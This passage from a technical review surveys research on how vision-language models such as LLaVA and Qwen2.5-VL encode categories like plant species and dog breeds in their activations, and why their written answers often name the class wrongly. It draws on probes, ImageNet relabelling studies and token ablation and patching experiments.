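Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give the nested arrangement a precise form. They start from what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to a language model's activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "mammal" words against "bird" words. If it did change those odds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". From this requirement they prove that, when such vectors exist for a parent category w and a child category z,

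v_w · (v_z − v_w) = 0

The child's vector is therefore the parent's vector plus a perpendicular part. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- animal = (3, 0, 0)
- dog = (3, 2, 0)
- cat = (3, −2, 0)
- Siberian husky = (3, 2, 1)
- whippet = (3, 2, −1)

The step from animal to dog is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to animal, and the step from dog to husky is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to dog. If a concept's score is the dot product of its vector with the activation, adding the dog vector raises the scores of husky and whippet by 13 each and that of cat by 5. This makes both breeds more likely relative to cat but leaves the odds between them unchanged. Adding husky minus whippet, (0, 0, 2), changes only the choice between the breeds. In this account, the model can vary the steps between levels separately, but "dog" and "Siberian husky" are not separate directions, since their cosine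 similarity is 0.96.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a text-only model, using the vectors in its unembedding matrix. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words using a variant of linear discriminant analysis. Along that vector, the remaining words had about the strength the theory predicts, while random words had almost none. Adding the vector for "animal rather than plant" raised the scores of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by −0.06. Individual pairs of words varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

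The perpendicular pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Before comparing vectors, Park and colleagues whiten the space, which means rescaling it so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in all directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same code to nonsense categories filled with random objects and to untrained word vectors, and found much the same geometry. Whitening makes word vectors closer to perpendicular, and random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically around 0.02.

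The pattern can arise without any meaning. For example, if a, b and c are three perpendicular word vectors, each of length 1, an invented category containing all three can be given the vector (a + b + c)/3. This vector's dot product with a is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3, so the step from the category to its member a is perpendicular to the category's vector.

Park and colleagues controlled for this by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child category's words were no longer a subset of its parent's. The pattern remained in the trained model but not for shuffled vectors, where the cosine was about −0.2. The held-out words are still the better evidence, because a random category gives no basis for predicting which new words belong to it.

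The same problem affects image activations. If we define the "dog" mean as the average of the breed means, the differences between the breed means and the "dog" mean add up to zero, so their average dot product with the "dog" mean is zero in any network, trained or not. A useful test has to check individual breeds and compare real groupings with invented ones.

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, apply the idea to CLIP-type models. They write a class vector as the sum of the steps leading to it, such as

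v_cat = v_animal + (v_mammal − v_animal) + (v_cat − v_mammal)

and then look for the path whose steps best reconstruct an image's vector. This identified an image's concepts more accurately than methods that ignore the tree. They also report that the embeddings support the geometric conditions. The geometry needs little room. WordNet has 14 levels and at most 25 children per category, which requires at least 14 + 25 − 1 = 38 dimensions. None of these experiments tested image tokens inside a decoder. Park and colleagues' whitening works only at the final layer, and they leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question.

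### Reading the hierarchy and answering questions about it

A VLM could hold a good hierarchy and still answer badly about it. *The LLM Bottleneck* tested this with about one million four-choice questions, such as which order the bird in a picture belongs to. All four options came from the same level of the taxonomy, and the three wrong ones were those that SigLIP rated most similar to the image. Besides accuracy at the finest level, the researchers measured hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA), the share of images for which the model is right at every level:

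HCA = (1/N) Σ_i Π_j [answer for image i at level j is correct]

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. One mistake anywhere on the path makes the whole product zero. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored as follows on the six taxonomies:

| Taxonomy | Levels | Finest classes | Finest level correct | Every level correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 4 | 200 | 65.5% | 43.8% |
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 6 | 4,271 | 41.6% | 17.7% |
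| Animals (iNaturalist) | 6 | 5,388 | 41.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet animals | 11 | 397 | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet artifacts | 7 | 491 | 85.2% | 16.5% |
| Food-101 | 4 | 84 | 90.5% | 43.1% |

On plants, the model was right on 72% of levels on average. If its mistakes at different levels were independent, it would get all six right at most 0.72⁶ ≈ 14% of the time, only a little below the actual 17.7%. Larger models did better but still got the species right more often than the whole path. GPT-4o reached 63.0% on plant species and 35.5% on whole paths.

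The researchers then trained linear probes on the average image token of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the encoder's output, after the projector and at the decoder's last layer. They used a separate probe for each level of the bird and plant taxonomies. The probes did about equally well at all three points and were more accurate and consistent than the model's own answers. On plant species, the probes were 65% accurate when choosing among 4,271 species, while the model was 41.6% accurate when choosing among four.

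That comparison favours the probes in one respect, because they learned from ten labelled photographs of every species, while the model had to rely on what it had already learned about the names. The researchers also report each probe's best test score during training, which inflates the result somewhat. More importantly, the image probes trained and tested on the same species, so a probe for plant families could succeed even if the activations have no common "family" direction, just as a probe can succeed on an arbitrary grouping of ImageNet classes. Although the probes can recover the broad category, this doesn't show that the model arranges plants in a tree.

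A test on text avoids this problem by using different species for training and testing. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL's language model only the name of a species and trained probes on its activations. In the deeper layers these probes were almost perfectly consistent, although the language model got only 64.2% of plant paths right when answering questions about the named species.

The researchers conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. After they adjusted for accuracy at the finest level, its consistency on text correlated at 0.86 with the whole model's consistency on images across taxonomies. Fine-tuning on plant questions, with the encoder and projector frozen, raised consistency from 17.7% to 29.3% on images and from 64.2% to 84.9% on text. The correlation rests on only a few taxonomies, but both results fit the finding from the probes that the visual information reaches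 the last layer.

The study also found Park and colleagues' perpendicular pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, before and after it was trained on images. But a model can have this pattern and still be unable to answer questions about the categories. Gemma-2B, the model Park and colleagues used, got only 1.1% of ImageNet animal paths right from text, and its instruction-tuned version got 16.7%.

### Similar vectors and mistakes

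Nesting might also make similar classes easier to confuse. In the example above, the husky and whippet vectors have a cosine of 0.86, against 0.37 for the husky and the cat, so a small disturbance could turn one breed into the other. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar vectors are associated with mistakes in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, using coloured shapes instead of ImageNet classes. For each object, such as a red square, they averaged the image tokens that represent it at the vision output of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, and subtracted the overall average.

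They then showed each model pictures of 2 to 40 shapes and asked whether a particular shape, the target, was present. Models made errors in both directions, missing targets that were present and reporting targets that were absent. Accuracy fell as the cosine similarity between the target and the most similar other shape in the picture rose. The correlation between this similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

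These correlations come from accuracies averaged over groups of trials, which removes much of the noise and makes them look stronger than they would trial by trial. Similar-looking shapes would also be harder to tell apart in almost any vision system. A second experiment, in which the models judged which of several colours was closest to a given one, partly addresses this. The similarity between concept vectors predicted the models' confidence better than the distance between hues did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 against 0.60 to 0.66. The two measures predicted which colour the models chose about equally well.

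The vectors also affect the output. Swapping one colour's average for another's changed the colour the models named in real photographs in 85% to 96% of attempts. Using directions from ordinary probes instead changed it in 3.7% of attempts in two of the three models.

A simplex or a tree describes these vectors only partly. Objects with the same colour have similar vectors, and so do objects with the same shape, so the two properties cross instead of nesting. The vectors for 100 hues form a closed loop, with the greens bunched together. ImageNet classes may cross in a similar way, since a husky resembles other dogs in one way and a wolf in another, but Savietto and colleagues did not test object classes.

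### What counts as a coarse distinction

These results might suggest that VLMs hold only coarse class information, enough to tell a dog from a pizza but not one breed from another. That describes the answers better than the activations. As the plant taxonomy gets deeper, the share of images for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B is right at every level so far falls steeply:

| Deepest level included | Number of groups | All correct so far |
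|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 98.8% |
| 2 | 14 | 90.5% |
| 3 | 85 | 65.3% |
| 4 | 286 | 51.9% |
| 5 | 1,702 | 35.2% |
| 6 (species) | 4,271 | 17.7% |

The gap between the probes and the model also widens with depth. When the researchers replaced the lookalike options with random ones, the model's accuracy on species rose from 41.6% to 93.8%. This suggests that it could usually place a plant in roughly the right part of the taxonomy but often could not tell close relatives apart.

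Linear probes can distinguish much finer categories. They were right 65% of the time on the 4,271 plant species, where random guessing would be right 0.02% of the time. On Ogata and Nakashima's 31 ImageNet concepts, the best accuracy was about 95%. Some of that gap may come from differences in the models and probing methods. The 65% accuracy suggests that the activations for each species have not collapsed to a single point, but the probes had only ten training photographs per species and may have missed some of the information.

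Categories high in WordNet can also be hard to identify. On ImageNet artifacts, the model named the specific object correctly 85.2% of the time but got the whole path right only 16.5% of the time. Groups such as "device" and "instrument" are vague, and the photographs often contain several objects. GPT-4o, given the object's name instead of its picture, got only 42.3% of these paths right, compared with 98.8% for birds, so many of the errors probably come from the categories themselves. Separating "device" from "instrument" with a linear probe may also be harder than separating two breeds of dog, because the images in such vague groups vary widely.

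## Why a model can encode the class and still name it wrongly

Linear probes beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own answers on plant species, and earlier work had found the same gap on ImageNet. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) showed LLaVA-1.5 7B the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and asked what type of object was in each photo. Only answers that contained the name of the labelled class counted as correct, and 22.8% did. CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's image encoder, got 74.8% by comparing each image with the 1,000 class names. The nine other VLMs in the study also scored lower than CLIP-type models on ImageNet. The best of the nine, GPT-4 Turbo, got 60.6% with the class names in its prompt.

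### Explanations tested in 2024

The wording of the question mattered little, since two rephrasings gave 19.7% and 21.6%. The number of candidate classes mattered more. LLaVA trailed CLIP by 46 points when the prompt listed 100 classes including the right one, and by 6 points when it listed only two. But LLaVA made about 24 times as many errors as CLIP with two classes, compared with about 7 times with 100.

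A better way of extracting the answer recovered a good part of the gap. Instead of letting LLaVA write freely, the researchers computed the probability it gave to each class name and picked the most probable one, which raised accuracy to 35.3%. Some names are likely whatever the picture shows, so they also tried correcting for that:

score(c) = t · p(name of c | image, question) + (1 − t) · p(name of c | question)

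When t is above 1, the second term is negative and penalises names that are likely even without the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LLaVA gives "golden retriever" a probability of 0.030 with a whippet photo and 0.025 with no photo, and gives "whippet" 0.020 and 0.001. The plain probability is higher for "golden retriever". With t = 2, "golden retriever" scores 0.035 and "whippet" scores 0.039, so the correct name ranks first. This correction raised accuracy to 47.6%, but it requires scoring 1,000 names for every image.

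| How LLaVA-1.5 7B or its encoder identifies the class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA writes an answer | 22.8% |
| Most probable class name | 35.3% |
| Most probable class name, corrected | 47.6% |
| CLIP compares the image with class names | 74.8% |
| Linear probe on LLaVA's last layer | 77.1% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 85.2% |
| LLaVA writes an answer after fine-tuning its projector | 85.7% |

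Zhang and colleagues tested whether the decoder destroys the class information by training linear probes on LLaVA's last layer. A probe on the activations averaged over all image and text positions reached 77.1% accuracy, and a probe on the last position alone reached 76.9%, so the class was still readable at the position where the answer begins.

Like the plant probes, this probe was trained on labelled photographs, which gave it an advantage over the model's own answers. The 30-point gap between 47.6% and 77.1% therefore overstates how often LLaVA encodes the class but names it wrongly. CLIP's accuracy rose from 74.8% with class names to 85.2% with a classifier trained on labelled images. If labels help a probe on LLaVA by a similar amount, about 10 of the 30 points come from the probe's training.

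The researchers also tested whether LLaVA names classes wrongly because it is trained to predict text rather than to choose among classes. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet with its usual text loss, using class names as the answers and updating only the projector. Its written answers then reached 85.7% accuracy, slightly better than a linear classifier on CLIP's features. The decoder's weights had not changed, so it could already write the class names once the projector gave it suitable vectors.

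The remaining explanation was the training data. LLaVA-1.5 was right on 82.7% of images from classes that occur more than 10,000 times in its training data, and on 3.0% of images from classes that occur fewer than 10 times. Across classes, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. This is probably not because common objects are easier to recognise, since CLIP's accuracy on the same classes was unrelated to these counts, and the correlation disappeared after LLaVA trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on captions that name the class also raised accuracy. On 102 kinds of flower, the original model scored 5.9%, compared with 92.0% after fine-tuning on captions that mention the flower's name and 97.6% after fine-tuning on questions about its name.

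Better naming also improved the model's answers to other questions about the object. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions that depend on the object's identity, such as where the animal in the picture comes from. Fine-tuning LLaVA on ImageNet together with its original instruction data raised its score by 11.8 points to 49.8%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet alone lowered the score to 30.6%, because the model lost some of its general abilities.

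### Wrong labels and strict answer matching

All these accuracies assume that ImageNet's labels are right, and those for written answers also assume that an answer is wrong unless it contains the exact class name. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. Their annotators relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, marking every ImageNet object in each picture. The 625 classes exclude most of the wildlife classes that only experts can tell apart, but include the dog breeds.

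They found one valid label for 57.8% of the images, several for 37.9% and none for 4.3%. The first two groups include the 9.6% of all images that had a valid label but whose original label was wrong. The 4.3% and 9.6% rates are both far higher than the 5 errors in 1,500 that ImageNet's organisers reported. The annotators saw the top 20 predictions from other models while they worked, which helped them notice overlooked objects but may also have biased their labels towards those predictions.

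Kisel and colleagues then gave five VLMs three kinds of task:

- In the open-world task, the model describes the object in its own words, and a text encoder matches the answer to the nearest class name.
- In the multiple-choice task, the model chooses among four names.
- In the closed-world task, the model sees all 1,000 names and has to return one of them exactly.

Multiple-choice tests overstate how well models can name an image's class. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o's accuracy against the original labels was 99.6% when the wrong options were random, 90.7% when they were classes that an image classifier often confuses with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 class names.

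In the closed-world task, models often reply with a name that isn't on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did so for 26.8% of images, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and GPT-4o for 5.3%. Earlier studies counted these replies as wrong, but Kisel and colleagues matched them to the nearest name on the list, a method they call CW+. The table gives each VLM's closed-world accuracy under exact matching, then its accuracy under CW+ or on the open-world task, whichever was higher. For comparison, it includes SigLIP 2 and EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

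| Model | Exact match, original labels | Best task, original labels | Best task, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.40% | 76.40% | 82.36% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.86% | 68.74% | 76.68% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14% | 64.31% | 72.57% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.40% | 62.00% | 70.58% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | – | 84.14% | 87.12% |
| EVA-02 | – | 90.13% | 90.04% |

The fifth VLM, PaliGemma 2, could not fit all the names into its prompt, and its open-world accuracy rose from 37.11% to 47.94% with the new labels.

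With exact matching and the original labels, GPT-4o trails EVA-02 by 14.7 points. Better matching and better labels reduce the gap to 7.7 points, so about half of it was an artefact of the scoring. Qwen3-VL's gap also falls by about half, from 26.3 to 13.4 points. InternVL3.5's gap falls by about a third, and LLaVA-OneVision's by nearly 60%, mostly because many of its replies were off-list. GPT-4o still trails SigLIP 2, which never trained on ImageNet's labels, by 4.8 points, and Qwen3-VL trails it by 10.4.

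With the new labels, every model gets credit for the 4.3% of images that have no valid label. Without those images, GPT-4o scores 81.6% and EVA-02 scores 89.6%, so the gap hardly changes. EVA-02 benefits from having learned ImageNet's labelling habits. On the 1,894 images where the annotators chose a single label different from the original, it was right on only 26.8%, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4o.

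The new labels contain mistakes too. The annotators rechecked the 2,972 images on which the new labels contradicted the original label, this time with anonymous suggestions from GPT-4o, SigLIP 2 and both sets of labels. After this second pass, GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from about 34% to 55%. That would raise its accuracy across all 31,250 images by about 2 points, although the other models might gain as well.

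The remaining gap could be larger on all 1,000 classes, since the relabelled part omits many of the species that are hardest to tell apart. It could also be smaller for the best current models, since the GPT-4o in the table is the August 2024 version and Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of problems with its API.

These results only partly weaken the 2024 finding. Kisel and colleagues did not test LLaVA-1.5, though its 22.8% accuracy is probably too low because some correct answers were marked wrong for their wording. Bad labels also cannot easily explain why the model's accuracy depends on how often a class name occurs in its training data, or why CLIP does so much better on the same images with the same labels.

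### Comparing models with their own encoders

A VLM that uses a CLIP-type encoder can be judged against the accuracy of the same encoder with its original text encoder. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) compared 15 VLMs with such baselines on ImageNet, flowers, pets and food. For each image, the model chose among the right name and the four wrong names that another CLIP-type model rated most similar to the picture. Molmo averaged 68.4%, while its baseline averaged 86.7%. Qwen2-VL, the best VLM in the study, came within 4.6 points of its baseline. The models only had to choose an option, so unusual wording cannot explain the gap.

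Ghosh and colleagues then retrained LLaVA-1.5 with one component changed at a time. Replacing its language model, Vicuna, with Qwen2 raised classification by 7.5 points and general question answering by about as much. A better encoder raised classification by 4.5 points and general scores by only 1.2, provided the projector was first trained on captions. Training the language model along with the projector during this caption stage added 5.5 points to classification without hurting other abilities. These results agree with the 2024 explanation that a model needs training in connecting images with names, even when its encoder and language model each already encode the class.

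But the encoder's features can also limit the answers. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tested both written answers and classification from image features, using 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 datasets of similar-looking categories. They attribute the failures to several causes, including weak visual features, poor links between images and words, and missing knowledge of the categories. Training the image features to match text can make similar categories harder to distinguish when the text is too general, for example when an albatross is captioned "bird". In specialised areas such as satellite and aerial images, though, the researchers found that understanding the categories was a bigger obstacle than telling the images apart.

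### Where along the model the information disappears

Probes at several points in a model can help show where the class is lost. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on the average output of the encoder, of the projector and of the decoder, and compared them with the model's written answers. It used broad categories from the Pascal VOC dataset, dog breeds from Stanford Dogs and bird species from the CUB dataset.

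| Model and dataset | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Decoder probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, Pascal VOC | 97.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, dogs | 90.4% | 87.2% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, dogs | 91.0% | 86.9% | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, dogs | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, birds | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |

For broad categories, there is almost no gap between what a model encodes and what it names. For breeds and species, accuracy falls only 3 to 5 points in the projector, and the large drop comes inside the decoder. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this drop to the training that joins the projector to the decoder. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's instruction examples concern dog breeds. A larger decoder helps. The 34-billion-parameter model names 49.4% of the dogs correctly, even though its encoder probe is about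 as accurate as the smaller model's.

A similar check also found category information at the projector in more recent models. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the projector's average output in 13 models, after pairing each question with an unrelated image. The probes identified which of 20 categories the attached image belonged to with 74.4% to 78.5% accuracy (chance is 5%). They could not identify the category that the question was about, so their accuracy did not come from clues in the questions.

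The decoder results are harder to reconcile. Chandhok and colleagues' probe on the decoder's output of LLaVA-1.5 7B reached 25.9% accuracy on dog breeds. On the same model, Zhang and colleagues got 77.1% on all of ImageNet, which includes dog breeds, and 96.2% on 102 kinds of flowers. The probes on Qwen2.5-VL described earlier also lost little accuracy between the projector and the last decoder layer. The studies used different prompts and may have averaged different output positions. Most of the evidence indicates that the class survives in the decoder, so the low figures for dogs and birds probably mean that it was hard to read from one particular average, not that the decoder had erased it.

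Researchers also disagree on which part to repair. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between two pictures. The VLMs did far worse than a direct readout of their own encoders, and often hardly better than chance. The visual information remained accessible throughout the model, and tuning the prompt helped only a little. When the encoder, the projector and the language model were fine-tuned separately, fine-tuning the language model helped most. For ImageNet classes, by contrast, the 2024 study found that fine-tuning the projector was enough.

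The tasks may explain the difference. The decoder can already write the names of dog breeds, so a new projector can turn a whippet's image tokens into vectors that lead to "whippet". No word expresses which of four points corresponds to a marked one, so the decoder itself has to learn to compare the points. Adjusting the projector can also help when the fault is in the decoder, since the new output can make up for the decoder's poor use of the old one.

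### Estimating how many errors come from unused information

The evidence so far comes from comparing average accuracies. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) instead examined how often a model has the information it needs when it answers wrongly. They tested LLaVA-1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 6,074 photographs and questions about the colour, material or shape of an object, such as the colour of a traffic light.

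Let φ = 1 when the model's activations contain enough evidence for the right answer, and φ = 0 when they don't. The quantity of interest is

μ = P(φ = 1 | the answer is wrong)

φ can't be observed directly, so the researchers use a probe as a proxy. At each layer, the probe multiplies the image tokens by the decoder's unembedding matrix and checks whether the right word, such as "red", ranks above competing words such as "green". A small classifier combines the results from all layers. A separate probe checks whether the model has located the object. Together, the two probes rank correct cases above incorrect ones 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen.

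The probe detected the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since it can be wrong in both directions, Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds on μ. Write M = 1 if the probe detects evidence and M = 0 if it doesn't. The probe misses evidence in all the cases where none exists and it behaves correctly, and in some others, so

P(M = 0 | error) ≥ (1 − μ) · P(M = 0 | error, φ = 0)

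The last factor is unknown. To replace it, they added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the probe then detected nothing. If this happens no more often than for images whose evidence is truly missing, then

μ ≥ 1 − P(M = 0 | error) / P(M = 0 | error, noise added)

For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6%, and the resulting lower bound of 77.5% implies a denominator of about 69%. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%. Making the object more prominent gives an upper bound by a similar argument.

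The lower bound on μ depends on the assumption about noise. A probe can respond to something other than the evidence, such as a fire engine's usual colour. Noise over the object may remove that clue, but an ordinary picture in which the model failed to register the evidence would keep it. The probe would then give a negative result more often on noisy images than on images that truly lack evidence, and the true μ could be lower than the bound.

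In an experiment that doesn't depend on this assumption, the researchers forced the decoder to attend more to the image tokens of the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of those in which it hadn't. The difference suggests that the probe picks up something that matters for the answer, but the intervention still failed on about three quarters of the errors it should have been able to fix. The study covers attributes, not object classes, so its percentages do not carry over to ImageNet, where rare names probably matter more.

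### Objects that have no name

If models depend on names to use what they see, they should do worst with things that have no name. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a matching task. The model sees a marked point or shape in one picture and picks its counterpart from four options in another. Some targets had familiar names, such as a bicycle pedal or a star, and others did not, such as the joint between two parts of the bicycle's frame or a random squiggle. The researchers compared the model's written answers with a direct readout, which picks the option whose internal vectors are most similar to the target's.

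On photographs, Qwen3-VL 8B's best written accuracy was 3.3 percentage points below the readout's for points with names and 13.7 percentage points below it for points without names. The contrast was stronger with drawn shapes. When Qwen3-VL 2B reasoned in writing, it matched 97.3% of known shapes correctly but only 29.0% of squiggles, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The readout matched 74.2% of the squiggles correctly.

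Shahgir and colleagues then taught the 2B model a name for each squiggle, using single pictures and no matching exercises. Its accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary words such as "cup", to 70.2% with human names and to 62.8% with random strings. In its written reasoning, the model now matched the names instead of the shapes. Fine-tuning directly on 1,000 pairs of squiggles, instead of teaching names, gave 98.7% accuracy on new squiggles and over 99% on simple mazes, which the model had never seen and had no names for. The researchers conclude that models rely on names because of their training, not because of a limit in their design.

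Every ImageNet class has a name, but a model may not have learned to connect that name with images of the class. A model that has seen the word "whippet" only in text may have about as much trouble naming a photo of a whippet as naming a squiggle. This would explain why models fail on rare classes and why captions that contain the missing names help.

### When a gap is only a bias in the output

A gap between a probe and a model's answers can also have a simpler cause, a bias towards one answer option. A model that favours option "A" whatever the question will often be wrong even if its scores track the right answer, and a probe trained on labelled examples learns to correct for that preference. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) cites such a case in text-only models, where probes recover answers obscured by bias in the output scores. A gap that disappears after calibration (fitting a small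 correction to the model's output scores) is therefore not evidence of a deeper failure.

Zhang applied this standard to the squiggle task and also objected to Shahgir and colleagues' readout. That readout directly reads the marked locations, which the model has to find, and it can succeed by detecting identical pixels. A fairer probe reads only the position from which the model answers. Qwen3-VL 8B was right on 41% of squiggles and this probe on 64%. The probe still led by 21.3 points after calibration, so output bias alone did not explain the gap in this case. The gap was 19.0 points for shapes with familiar names, which suggests that names raise both accuracies without explaining the difference between them. For the 2B model, the gap on familiar shapes vanished after calibration.

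On photographs of different objects of the same kind, the probe at the answer position did no better than the calibrated answers. The matching information was present in the image tokens but did not reach that position. Where the probe did do better, editing the activations along the directions it used changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model apparently did not use the signal the probe detected when answering.

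A model's output scores can contain much information that its chosen word does not show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, and trained probes on the scores for the first word of the reply. The scores for "yes" and "no" revealed little else about the scene, but probes given the scores for more words could also identify properties of the object that the question did not mention, such as its material.

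Zhang's test could be adapted to ImageNet by using labelled images to fit one offset per class to LLaVA's 1,000 name scores, then comparing the result with the probe. The 2024 study used a cruder correction, which subtracts each name's probability without the image and learns nothing from labels. Combined with scoring names instead of reading free text, it closed 24.8 of the 54.3 points between LLaVA's written answers and its probe. Fitted offsets might close more, since LLaVA's errors depend strongly on how often it has seen each name. They could not help with a class whose score doesn't rise when the object is in the picture, and that failure would be real evidence that the model cannot connect what it encodes with the name.

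## Which image tokens and layers carry the class to the answer

When a VLM names the dog in a photograph, information about the dog has to travel from the image tokens to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Linear probes cannot trace this path, so researchers disturb the model while it runs and see how this affects the answer.

### Blanking, blocking and copying

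Token ablation blanks some of the image tokens before the decoder processes them. If S is the set of positions to blank and e_i is the token at position i, the decoder receives

e_i′ = ē if i is in S, and e_i otherwise

where ē is the average image token over many photographs. Setting the tokens to zero would be simpler, but the decoder might then fail just because it has never met a zero vector. The average token looks more like a normal input and contains nothing specific to the photograph.

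Attention knockout leaves the tokens alone and cuts connections between positions. In each decoder layer, position t gathers information from position s with the weight

a_ts = exp(q_t · k_s / √d + M_ts) / Σ_u exp(q_t · k_u / √d + M_tu)

where q_t and k_s are vectors of length d that the layer computes from the two positions. M_ts is normally 0 if s comes before t and −∞ if it comes after, which stops the decoder from looking ahead. To cut a connection, researchers set M_ts to −∞ for an earlier position too. Its weight becomes 0 and the other weights grow to fill the gap. If the last position gave 20% of its attention to the image tokens, a knockout reduces that to 0 and makes its other weights 1.25 times larger.

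For activation patching, the copying method from Huang and Chang's counting study, researchers can compute a restoration score. Suppose the same question accompanies a photo of a pizza and a photo of a dog. The score measures how far copying activations from the dog run into the pizza run moves the answer towards "dog":

R = [P(dog | pizza photo, patched) − P(dog | pizza photo)] / [P(dog | dog photo) − P(dog | pizza photo)]

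If the three probabilities are 0.61, 0.01 and 0.81, then R = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

Ablation and knockout remove information, so they show whether the model can answer without it. Knockouts alone can't show which route the model normally uses, because a model with two routes to the answer could still answer correctly when either one is knocked out. Patching leaves information about two photographs in different parts of the network, and the answer shows which photograph's information the model uses.

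### The object's own tokens

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, blanked tokens in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with annotated object outlines. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 to list the objects in each picture, choosing from COCO's categories, and checked whether one particular object was in the list. To limit guessing from context, they kept only objects that all the models recognised in the original photograph and missed when the object was painted out. LLaVA-7B still named only 58.1% of the 2,248 remaining objects in the main test, so the filter presumably used a looser criterion than the test did.

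| Image tokens blanked | Share of all image tokens | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.10% | 65.30% |
| Object without its outermost tokens | 3% | 55.29% | 65.48% |
| Whole object | 8% | 19.44% | 31.41% |
| Object and the tokens next to it | 14% | 11.25% | 15.12% |
| Random tokens | 8% | 56.58% | 63.89% |
| Random tokens | 48% | 54.80% | 61.34% |

Blanking the object's tokens lowered LLaVA-7B's score by 38.7 points, while blanking the same number of random tokens lowered it by 1.5. InternVL3.5 8B's score fell from 83.3% to 33.2% without the object's tokens, and the same test on the Pascal VOC photographs gave a similar pattern. The information needed to name the object is therefore mostly in the tokens that cover it.

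The table also shows that these tokens are highly redundant. Blanking the middle of the object and leaving only its outline made little difference. Blanking nearly half of all tokens at random, which would leave about half of the object's tokens intact, also made little difference. InternVL processes each picture twice, as a small overview and as enlarged tiles. Blanking the object in only one of these views lowered the score by 6.6 or 9.5 points, depending on the view, compared with 50.1 points when both were blanked.

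Some information about the object spreads to its surroundings, probably in the encoder, since accuracy fell further when the researchers also blanked the neighbouring tokens. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, had found that the neighbours mattered more for small objects, which covered 2–4% of the picture. LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning 33% of the objects it had named before when they blanked only the object's tokens, and 72% when they also blanked the neighbouring tokens. Blanking a similar number of random tokens gave 2%. This test probably used only about 40 images, because LLaVA-1.5's percentages are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, although the paper describes a dataset of 4,318. On LLaVA-Phi, a smaller relative, the figures were 83% with the neighbours and 9% for random tokens.

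Both groups also tested register tokens, a few background tokens with unusually large norms that seem to store information about the whole image. Blanking them had almost no effect on naming, so LLaVA does not get the class from them.

The order of the image tokens matters even less. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all of them at the decoder's input, LLaVA-7B's classification accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.4%, and InternVL's fell from 83.3% to 81.2%. LLaVA's score for drawing a box around the object fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, which shows that the shuffle destroyed the layout. The decoder evidently doesn't need the layout to name an object. The shuffle came after the encoder, when each token already contained information about its surroundings, so the result doesn't mean that the model could recognise a dog from scrambled pixels. The result does help explain why probes on the average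 image token work so well, since averaging also discards the order.

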